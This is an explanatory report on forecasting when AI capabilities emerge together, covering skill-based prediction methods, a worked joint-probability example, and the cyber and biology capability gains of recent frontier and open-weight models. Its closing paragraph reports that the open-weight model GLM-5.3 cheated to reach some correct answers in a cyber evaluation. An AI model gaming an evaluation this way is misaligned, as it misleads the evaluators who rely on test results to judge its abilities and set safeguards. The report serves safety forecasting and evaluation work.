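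They tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, they cut the computation limit to a quarter, because many models below the original limit were already close to perfect. On all four tasks, the method's mean squared error for the stronger models was much lower than that of predictions from training computation alone. When they varied the dividing line between weak and strong models, the method's overall error was again much lower in seven of eight set-ups.

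Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the four tasks held up well, while those for GSM8K without written reasoning followed the general trend but were further off. In a separate test, the curve for transliterating from the phonetic alphabet didn't match the stronger models' scores. Because this kind of forecast can only use skills that the benchmarks measure, Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight benchmarks may not cover the abilities this task needs.

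Solving the published equations for three pass marks gives the computation, in Llama 2 terms, at which each task emerges.

| Task | 20% correct | 50% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²² | 7.5 × 10²² |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Unscrambling words | 2.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Questions in Persian | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

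Subtraction and multiplication emerge together if the pass mark is 20%, but at 80% multiplication needs almost six times as much computation as subtraction. A forecaster who chose the pass mark after seeing these curves could argue either that the two emerge together or that they emerge separately.

The three numbers predict well but are a poor guide to which skills a task needs. When Ruan and colleagues rewrote the subtraction curve in terms of the original benchmarks, the largest weight (34) was on a multilingual test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. A programming test had a weight of 20, and no other benchmark had a positive weight above 3. Subtraction doesn't seem to require understanding pronouns, so the weights probably reflect which kinds of model happened to be good at arithmetic.

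The formula is also compensatory, so it can't represent a task that stays unsolvable until the last missing skill arrives.

The method's main limitation for forecasters is that it requires the new model's benchmark scores, so the model must already exist. It also requires some weaker models that have begun to do the task, but forecasts are often about tasks that no model can do yet. When Ruan and colleagues extended their tests to a newer set of benchmarks, they left out IFEval and MuSR because no open model did well enough on them yet.

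### Projecting skills to a model that nobody has trained

One could instead fit a separate trend to each model family's training computation, but most families have too few models. Ruan and colleagues found that an accurate projection usually requires at least five. Even then, the projections for the Qwen1.5 and OPT families were each good on one of the two tasks tested and bad on the other.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by assuming that skills grow in the same way in every family, from different starting levels. For a model with *s* parameters trained on *t* tokens, the level of skill *k* is

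aₖ + bₖ log *s* + cₖ log *t* + dₖ (log *s*)(log *t*)

Only the starting levels, aₖ, differ between families. They capture everything particular to a developer, such as the quality of the data. Each benchmark score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a family's starting levels, and the formula then gives the skills of a larger model before anyone trains it.

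Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks by setting aside one model family at a time and using only its smallest model to predict the rest. Sloth's average error was similar to or lower than that of the other methods. The most relevant of these predicted each benchmark separately from model size and training tokens, without shared skills. It and Sloth had similar errors on many benchmarks, so a few shared skills describe the scores compactly, but the test gives only modest evidence that they are needed.

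When the researchers used three skills, they interpreted them as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended heavily on both size and the amount of training text. When they used four, the instruction-following skill no longer had a clear interpretation. Whether two tasks share a skill can therefore depend on how many skills the analyst chooses, as with SkillEval's clusters.

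Another of their experiments comes close to the full procedure. They left out the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and projected the skills of both. Separately, they used other models to fit the relationship between skills and scores on HumanEval, a programming test. They then predicted the two missing scores with reasonable accuracy. They did the same for the instruction-tuned version on a test of emotional intelligence. This is encouraging, but the evidence is three predictions about two closely related models, each for a single task.

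Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that Sloth usually needs data from at least one model in the family. It also predicts skills from a model's size and amount of training text, not from a date, so the forecaster must separately estimate when a developer will train such a model. If that model is a year late, every task that depends on it will be late too, even if the tasks share no skills.

### Matching abilities to the demands of a new task

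Both methods need scores on the target task from existing models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents a method, ADeLe, that needs only the text of the task. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 or above on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it gets half the items right, counting only items on which no other demand is rated higher.

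The researchers rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from the ratings. A preprint appeared in March 2025, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the final version was published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. The published results are almost the same as the preprint's. For GPT-4o, the ADeLe Team reports an AUC of 88 on new items from familiar tasks and 85 on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the result as about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. This seems to confuse the two tests, and an AUC is not a percentage of correct predictions.

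The main baseline was a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Averaged over the 15 models, it matched ADeLe on familiar tasks, with an AUC of 84 for both. On unfamiliar tasks ADeLe had a small lead, 81 against 79. ADeLe had a larger advantage in calibration, with a typical gap between predicted and actual success rates of about 2 percentage points, against 7.5 for the baseline. Calibration matters more for a joint forecast than a slightly better ranking of easy and hard items, because the forecast multiplies and adds probabilities.

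The supplement to the published paper reports how well the method works with fewer ratings.

| Ratings used | New items, familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| The six most useful | 81 | 78 | 74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and guessability | 83 | 80 | 73 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 74 | 70 | 64 |

The three ratings in the last row cover how unusual an item is, how much work it involves and how easily a model could guess the answer. They aren't skills in the sense used here, but they account for much of the predictive power on familiar tasks. The other 16 ratings clearly improve predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks, though much of that improvement may come from identifying items that are hard for every model, as in SkillEval, rather than from each model's own profile.

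The random forest learns from a model's own answers, so it can't be used for a model that doesn't exist yet. The supplement also tests a formula that needs only abilities and demands, so a forecaster could use it with projected abilities. The formula calculates σ(ability − demand) for each demand, then combines the results and a term for guessability in a generalised mean. The mean's exponent *r* determines how much strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

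Suppose a task has two demands at level 4, and a model has abilities of 6 and 2. The two terms are 0.88 and 0.12. Their ordinary average (*r* = 1) is 0.50, so the strength largely makes up for the weakness. Their geometric mean (*r* = 0) is 0.32, and a rule that counted only the weakest ability, as DINA does in effect, would give 0.12. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* got its best results with *r* = 0.25, which had an average AUC of 76, compared with 74 for each of the other two values. Partial compensation fits these items slightly better than full compensation, but the differences are too small to settle the rule for any particular task, and none of the three values closely approximates DINA's rule.

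Two features of the ability scores could distort a joint forecast. An item at level 4 on both logic and scientific knowledge counts towards both abilities, so a model that fails it for lack of knowledge also gets a lower logic score. This could make the two skills seem to advance together. The scores are also least certain for the strongest models, which still solve many of the items rated 5 or above. To complete the curve of success against level, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the weight, so a strong model's score of 7 or 8 depends partly on it.

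The profiles suggest that some skills may improve together. Models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary models at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information, and at questions about what other people think. The last result is based on only about 300 items, and the models also differed in ways other than training. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. A projection based on size alone would therefore miss gains in reasoning that come from a change in training.

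The three methods need different information and have passed different tests.

| Method | Needed from the new model | Needed for the task | What the main test held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on standard benchmarks | Scores of weaker models | Stronger models |
| Sloth | Its size, training tokens and usually a smaller relative | Scores of other models | Larger models in a family |
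| ADeLe | Its answers to other rated items | Ratings of the task's demands | Tasks and whole benchmarks |

None of these tests involved a new model and a new task at once. A forecaster could project ADeLe's ability estimates with a growth formula like Sloth's, but the errors of the two methods would add up, and these tests don't measure the total.

### A joint forecast for two tasks

Suppose a forecaster uses these methods and their own judgement to estimate the probability that a model will have each skill by the chosen date, and arrives at 0.6 for tracking quantities (skill 1), 0.9 for Python (skill 2) and 0.9 for bookkeeping (skill 3). Assume for now that the skills arise independently, that each task needs both of its skills, and that slips and guesses are rare enough to ignore.

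Task A needs skills 1 and 2, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Task B needs skills 1 and 3 and has the same probability. Both tasks need all three skills between them, so the probability of both is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486

If the tasks were independent, the probability of both arriving would be 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29, rather than 0.486. The probability of neither arriving is 1 − 0.54 − 0.54 + 0.486 = 0.41, compared with 0.21 under independence. The shared skill makes it more likely that both tasks arrive or that neither does, and it lowers the probability of only one arriving from 50% to 11%.

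The forecast should change as soon as a model can do one of the tasks. If a model can do task A, it must be able to track quantities, so task B depends only on bookkeeping and the probability that it can do task B rises from 0.54 to 0.90. If the date passes and no model can do task A, the probability that one can do task B falls to 0.12.

These numbers depend on the assumptions, as the table shows.

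| Situation | A | B | Both | Neither | B once A is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map is right | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| The tasks are independent | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Models already have skill 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| B also needs an unlisted skill (probability 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| The forecaster is 70% sure the skill is shared | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
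| No shared skill, but progress may be fast or slow | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.78 |

When models already have the shared skill, a forecaster learns nothing about task B from seeing them succeed at task A. The forecaster therefore has to test current models directly for the shared skill before using the map, for instance with short problems that involve changing quantities but no code or accounts.

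Leaving a skill out of the forecast causes the largest error after AI systems become able to do task A. The forecaster would then raise the probability of task B to 0.90, when it should be 0.45.

The fifth row covers the opposite error, which is to treat tracking a variable in a program and tracking a balance in a ledger as one skill because they have the same name, when they are separate skills. Suppose each skill has a probability of 0.6 and the forecaster is 70% sure that they are the same skill. The probability of both tasks is 0.486 if they share a skill and 0.29 if they don't, so the forecast is 0.7 × 0.486 + 0.3 × 0.29 = 0.43. The forecaster could estimate the 70% from how often the two tasks still share a skill when another labeller or prompt produces the map.

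The last row makes it hardest to conclude that tasks emerge together because they share a skill. It assumes the two tasks have no skill in common, but progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each task has a probability of 0.90 in a fast year and 0.18 in a slow one, which averages 0.54. The probability of both is then half of 0.90² plus half of 0.18², or 0.42. General progress alone therefore raises the joint probability above its value under independence by about two-thirds as much as the shared skill did. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10, the increase would match the shared skill's.

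A third task can help separate shared skills from general progress as explanations for the link between A and B. Suppose task C is about as hard as A and B but doesn't involve tracking quantities, Python or bookkeeping. If the skill map is right and skills arrive independently, seeing a model succeed at A should leave the probability of C unchanged. If general progress explains the link, C should become more likely too. In practice both will contribute, so the forecaster should first allow for a fast or slow year and then check whether the probability of B still rises more than that of C.

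### Arriving by a date and arriving together

The probability that both tasks arrive by a date, 0.486, is different from the probability that they arrive at the same time. If the 0.9 for Python and for bookkeeping is the forecaster's confidence that models already have those skills, then tracking quantities is the only skill still to come, and the tasks will emerge together if both emerge.

The result is different if all three skills are still missing. If each arrives at a constant rate that gives it the stated probability by the end of the year, the probability that tracking quantities arrives last of the three and within the year is only 0.22. So when both tasks arrive within the year, one arrives before the other more than half the time. The 0.22 matters more than the 0.486 to someone who needs time to react to task A before task B appears.

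Five tasks have 32 possible combinations, so the sums soon become unmanageable as tasks are added, and simulation is easier. In each draw, the forecaster samples a pace of progress, a plausible task-to-skill map and an arrival date for each missing skill, then records which tasks become solvable and when. After 10,000 draws, the share in which a given combination occurs is its estimated probability. The same draws show which tasks would serve as early warnings for others.

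### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should record the probabilities before the new models appear, as Ruan and colleagues did with their curves. A demanding test would hold out both later models and whole tasks, using skill estimates from models released before a cut-off date and a map made without any answers to the held-out tasks.

The score has to cover joint outcomes. One suitable measure is the log score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The first, second and last forecasts in the earlier table would score as follows.

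| What happens | Shared skill | Independent tasks | Fast or slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks arrive | 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| Only task A, or only task B | 2.92 | 1.39 | 2.13 |
| Neither arrives | 0.90 | 1.55 | 1.08 |

All three forecasts give each task a probability of 0.54, so scoring the tasks separately would give the forecasts the same score. Good predictions of individual tasks therefore don't show whether a method can predict joint emergence.

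If the shared-skill forecast is right, it will beat the forecast that treats tasks as independent by an average of 0.35 per pair of tasks, and about 14 independent pairs would put that advantage two standard errors above zero. Its average advantage over the forecast based on general progress would be only 0.055, which would take about 115 pairs to establish by the same standard. Pairs tested on the same new model don't count as independent, because a single strong release can bring many capabilities at once. A realistic test would therefore need either many tasks and several generations of models, or control tasks like C, which make each comparison more informative.

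At least three rivals belong in the comparison:

- A one-ability forecast that projects a single capability score, with its uncertainty, and gives each task its own difficulty. This already allows for fast and slow progress.
- A simple trend line for each task, fitted to dates or training computation. The forecaster can link the tasks by using how often past errors on them went in the same direction.
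- The skill-based forecast with the skills shuffled among tasks of similar difficulty. If the real map does no better, the named skills are adding nothing.

The one-ability forecast is the most important of these. The first of Ruan's three numbers alone explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and a rival to Sloth that didn't use shared skills had similar errors on many benchmarks. A skill map could easily beat a forecast that treats capabilities as independent and still add nothing to a well-calibrated forecast of general progress.

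None of the three methods has been tested this way. Ruan and colleagues, Maia Polo and colleagues and the ADeLe researchers all score one task, benchmark or item at a time, so their results can't show whether the methods would predict joint outcomes correctly. The same is true of SkillEval and of the study that predicted learning curves from internal similarity.

Ruan's published curves could be used for a modest first test. For each of the 20 later models, one could calculate how far its subtraction and multiplication scores were above or below the predictions. If the two errors tended to have the same sign, but the errors on subtraction and Persian questions didn't, the arithmetic tasks would share something that the three general dimensions don't capture. Many of the later models may be too close to perfect on arithmetic for this comparison to work, in which case it would need harder tasks.

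## Anticipating groups of dangerous capabilities

A wrong forecast about the Python and ledger tasks would do little damage. The same methods matter more for capabilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out long projects without supervision. The phrase "group of dangerous capabilities" can mean two things, and each needs a different forecast.

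A "group of dangerous capabilities" may mean capabilities that are each dangerous alone and likely to arrive together. The forecaster then wants to know whether developers will need safeguards in several areas at once. The phrase may also mean capabilities that do serious harm only in combination. In that case, the danger begins when the last capability arrives, just as a task becomes solvable when the last missing skill does.

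A cyberattack requires a combination of this sort, because the attacker must both find a weakness in software and develop an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of that weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate capabilities. The evidence suggests that AI models were already good at finding weaknesses when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that the new model was a clear advance in exploiting them. If so, exploit development arrived last, and a forecaster who tracked only how well models found weaknesses would have had little warning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they were most concerned about one model being able both to produce the components of an attack and to assemble them into a complete one.

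As with the Python and ledger tasks, a link between two capabilities makes it more likely that both emerge or that neither does. A forecaster who wrongly treats them as independent will therefore underestimate the risk of a harmful combination and overestimate the risk that at least one dangerous capability emerges.

### Signs that dangerous capabilities rise together

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes large gains in three of the risk areas where AISI tests advanced models. In cyber, models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Models also overtook PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology and chemistry.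 General progress would also produce gains in all three areas, so these results are weak evidence of a shared skill.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers, and compared the results with a general capability score from twelve ordinary benchmarks. The rank correlation between hazardous knowledge and general capability was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. The paper reports these correlations as negative because it counts hazardous knowledge as unsafe.

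If we treat these figures as loadings on a general factor, general ability alone predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between biology and cyber (0.875 × 0.860). Only a correlation clearly above that would suggest that the two areas share something more specific. The questions also test knowledge rather than the ability to use it, and some can be answered with simple test-taking tricks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

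Sometimes one release crosses two thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards for models at a capability level it calls High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes that model as the first in the fast Instant series to be treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology/chemistry. But releases are a coarse measure of when capabilities emerge. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant, so the natural comparison is with GPT-5.3 Instant, and the two capabilities could have emerged at quite different times between those releases.

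### Signs that they separate

Other assessments rated the same model highly in some areas but not in others. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was the company's strongest model yet on cyber tasks but remained well below its human engineers at automating AI research. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for new weapons, though it called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

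Mixed verdicts don't prove that the capabilities develop separately, because people choose the thresholds and may have set one much higher than another. Comparing each capability with its own past trend avoids this problem. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos 5 was modestly better than that at cyber. Yet Anthropic found that its progress in AI research was on the expected trend, and tests by METR, an outside research organisation, were consistent with that. The unusual gain in cyber evidently did not bring an equally unusual gain in AI research. This is the best evidence that the capabilities develop separately, although Anthropic and Epoch AI drew their trends by different methods.

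A model can also be strong at one cybersecurity skill and weaker at others. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), reportedly beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test built from past software vulnerabilities. It did less well on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

AISI found another split, between short tasks and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack without help. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. On a 32-step range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out. A map with one column for "cyber" would not show this difference. AISI gives the range results less weight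 because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

### Was the cyber jump a by-product?

A jump in one capability is a warning about others only if they have a common cause. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its cyber skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. AISI took a similar view after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyber ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more guarded, reporting that AISI said further increases could follow quickly if general improvements are the cause.

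Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts this account and suspects that explicit reinforcement learning was the main cause of the cyber gains, but outsiders cannot inspect the training to check.

General progress clearly played some part. Mythos Preview also rose above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi finds this unsurprising because the model is larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of cyber ability in the same month, so the cause was probably not specific to Anthropic. But the two companies could have made the same training choices, and neither the index result nor GPT-5.5's cyber ability shows how much of the 7-month lead would remain after accounting for general capability.

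Answering that requires something like the residual test. Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch now also has a cyber index that adds 34 of them. The two indices have comparable scales, so a model that scores much higher on the cyber index is better at cyber than its general capability predicts. If the leading models mostly score about the same on both, that supports the view that cyber capability is a by-product of general capability.

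Which tests can warn of cyber ability depends on where that ability comes from. If it follows from coding and autonomy, progress on ordinary software projects is a warning sign for any developer's models. If it comes from targeted training, the two are linked only while developers choose to train for both. The link between computer use and long projects in Claude models may be of this second kind.

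### The second arrival, in open-weight models

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers control access and can monitor users or withdraw the model. They appear later in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and nobody can recall. This delay gives defenders time to prepare. If it is longer in some areas than in others, capabilities that emerged together in closed models may emerge at different times in open ones.

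At first sight, open models are further behind closed ones in cyber than overall. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had found that the best open models had trailed by an average of only 4 months on its general index since January.

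Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of such estimates, and two rounds of AISI testing help put these figures in context. The more recent round, reported in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Source and date | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability, average | About 3 |
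| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index, average since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack, best open model | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | New, better-defended simulated attacks | 4 to 5 |

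Epoch AI's figures for its general and cyber indices suggest a real difference in how far open models lag, but one figure is an average over several months and the other describes a single model five months later. A sudden jump at the frontier can also lengthen the measured lag, because an open model just short of the new level matches only the frontier models from before the jump. Open models were about as far behind on furniture, so long lags are not unique to dangerous capabilities.

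Differences between methods also matter when forecasting combinations of capabilities. In July, the open model GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short cyber tasks but almost 7 months behind on the long attack. The longer lag was the right one for assessing the risk of complete attacks by open models, because they still lacked the ability to sustain one.

By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but AISI's December results support the same conclusion. There is less evidence about open models' biology capabilities. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber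 and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is consistent with cyber and biology capabilities advancing together, but "a few months" is too imprecise to show whether the two lags were equal.

### Removing one capability and keeping the rest

Correlations among released models can't show whether a model could have one capability without the others, because most developers train on similar text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could be misused. The simplest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Another version kept listed documents in the final stage if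 a second program classified them as harmless, and removed about 5% there.

The researchers also tested the models without showing them the options side by side, to exclude tricks such as picking the longest option. On these questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology. They showed no apparent net loss on tests outside biology, which included 53 subjects from MMLU, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. They also resisted relearning the hazardous biology when trained further on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

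Ren's correlation of 0.875 between hazardous biology and general capability therefore describes models whose developers left the relevant text in the training data. If more developers filter their data, the correlation should weaken, and forecasts based on general capability will overestimate their models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Several developers said in 2025 that they filter out harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues note that none gave precise details, so outsiders can't easily tell which models the correlation still applies to.

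The experiment used small models and tested their knowledge of facts. Practical skills, such as troubleshooting an experiment, may depend much more on ordinary science and be harder to remove. Cyber capabilities would probably be even harder to separate, since a model that can write and debug software already has much of what it needs to find security flaws. No comparable experiment on cyber capabilities seems to exist.

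In a further test, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. So a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still do a task that needs it if someone connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model may then contribute little, because a person could have used the same search engine directly.

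### Drawing a skill map for one risk area

A forecaster can start from the harm and work backwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its guidance on threat modelling that developers first identify the most severe potential outcomes, using past attacks, expert surveys and workshops, and then write detailed scenarios. From each scenario, a forecaster can infer which capabilities an attacker would need, and then check which of them published evaluations have measured.

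The map below does this for cyber capabilities, using only the general descriptions that evaluators have published. The entries are rough judgements, and a second person should write their own before seeing these.

| Evaluation | Finding a weakness | Exploiting a weakness | Sustaining a long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym (known weaknesses in real software) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SCONE-Bench (programs that handle cryptocurrency) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
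| AISI's cyber ranges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AISI's hour-long software tasks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CTI-REALM (writing rules that detect attacks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI reports that much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from large jumps on the evaluations in the first three rows. All three require exploitation, so the jumps would fit exploitation having been the last missing skill. A general gain could also have produced them, because these benchmarks had room to improve, while the model was close to the highest possible score on two others, CyberGym and Cybench. CTI-REALM can serve as a control because it requires security knowledge but none of the three skills. If a new model's score jumps there as well, exploitation is a poor explanation for the improvement.

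The map also has no row that tests only the skill of finding a weakness, so by Gu and Xu's conditions the scores can't determine which models have it. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it had to use indirect evidence. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview, but also with a programme that gave defenders up to $100 million of free use, so more searching could explain it. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

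Broad columns may need splitting. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI security, points out that finding and exploiting weaknesses differs significantly between settings, such as a website seen only from outside and a workstation running known software. A model could have the skill in one setting but not the other.

Long evaluations can help locate the missing skill. On the 32-step range, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a cyber skill needed for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Testing the step separately would help distinguish the two. If the model passes it alone but fails it within the sequence, it probably lacks the ability to sustain the plan, and the main thing to monitor is then performance on ordinary long software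 projects.

### Choosing early-warning tasks

A good warning task requires the skill that the forecaster expects models to acquire last among those the dangerous task needs. It should also be easier than the dangerous task, so that models pass it sooner, and harmless enough to run often. A task that requires only skills models already have is not useful as a warning, however closely it resembles the dangerous task.

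Well-known benchmarks are also often unsuitable because leading models already score close to the maximum on them and, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns, published solutions may be in the training data. These benchmarks can still show that a weaker model has reached a known level, so one that is no longer useful for testing a new closed model may still work as a warning task for the open-weight models behind it.

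How much notice a warning task gives depends on the pace of progress. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated 8 months. If a warning task takes a person a quarter as long as the dangerous one, models that can just complete the warning task need two more doublings to complete the dangerous one. That gives about 9 months' notice at the faster pace and 16 at the slower.

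Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If a model arrived 7 months early, as Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview did, 9 months' notice would shrink to about 2. Testing checkpoints during development can recover some of the lost notice, but early results can underestimate the final model. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave selected partners in April was much stronger.

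### Linking the tests in safety frameworks

In their published decisions under their frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic judge each risk area against its own threshold. This suits areas that are separate and makes clear which safeguards a result requires. But a result in one area does not formally affect when another is tested.

Developers already act on dangerous capabilities in a single area before they are certain a model has them. O'Brien and colleagues give three examples from 2025. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach one of the company's critical levels within a few months. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

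A linked framework would extend this caution across areas. When a model passes one test, the developer would bring forward tests of capabilities that the map connects to it:

- An unusual gain on long software projects would bring forward the cyber ranges, because both need a sustained plan.
- A pass on exploit development would bring forward tests that combine it with finding weaknesses.
- A new search or laboratory tool would bring forward the biology tests, even if the model itself had not changed.

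When a model passes a test in one area, developers should test it sooner in the other, but the pass alone should not trigger the other area's safeguards. The evidence that the two areas share skills is too weak to justify that, and Mythos 5 shows that a model can lead in cyber capabilities without standing out in AI research.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

An automated test costs little. AISI paid roughly $85 for each long run on its range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Delaying a release, restricting access, or running a thorough assessment with human experts costs far more. The forecaster needs to decide how strong a warning must be to justify those steps.

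Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model has a dangerous capability. A model that has it passes the warning task 90% of the time, and a model that lacks it passes 30% of the time because it is strong in general. A pass raises the chance from 10% to 25%, and a fail lowers it to about 1.6%. If discovering the capability too late would be 20 times as bad as doing a thorough assessment, the assessment is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 5%. The developer should therefore do the assessment after a pass and can wait after a fail.

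If late discovery would cost 100 times as much as the assessment, the assessment is worthwhile whenever the probability that a model has the capability is above 1%. Even the models that failed the warning task are above that threshold. For the most severe harms, early-warning tasks should therefore influence the order and timing of assessments, but not whether they happen. Nobody knows these costs precisely, and the calculation assumes that the assessment always finds the capability if it is present.

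Some false alarms occur when a model passes an evaluation without using the skill it is meant to test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 cheated to get some of its correct answers in a cyber evaluation. Evaluators have to check how a model solved the task before they credit it with the skill.

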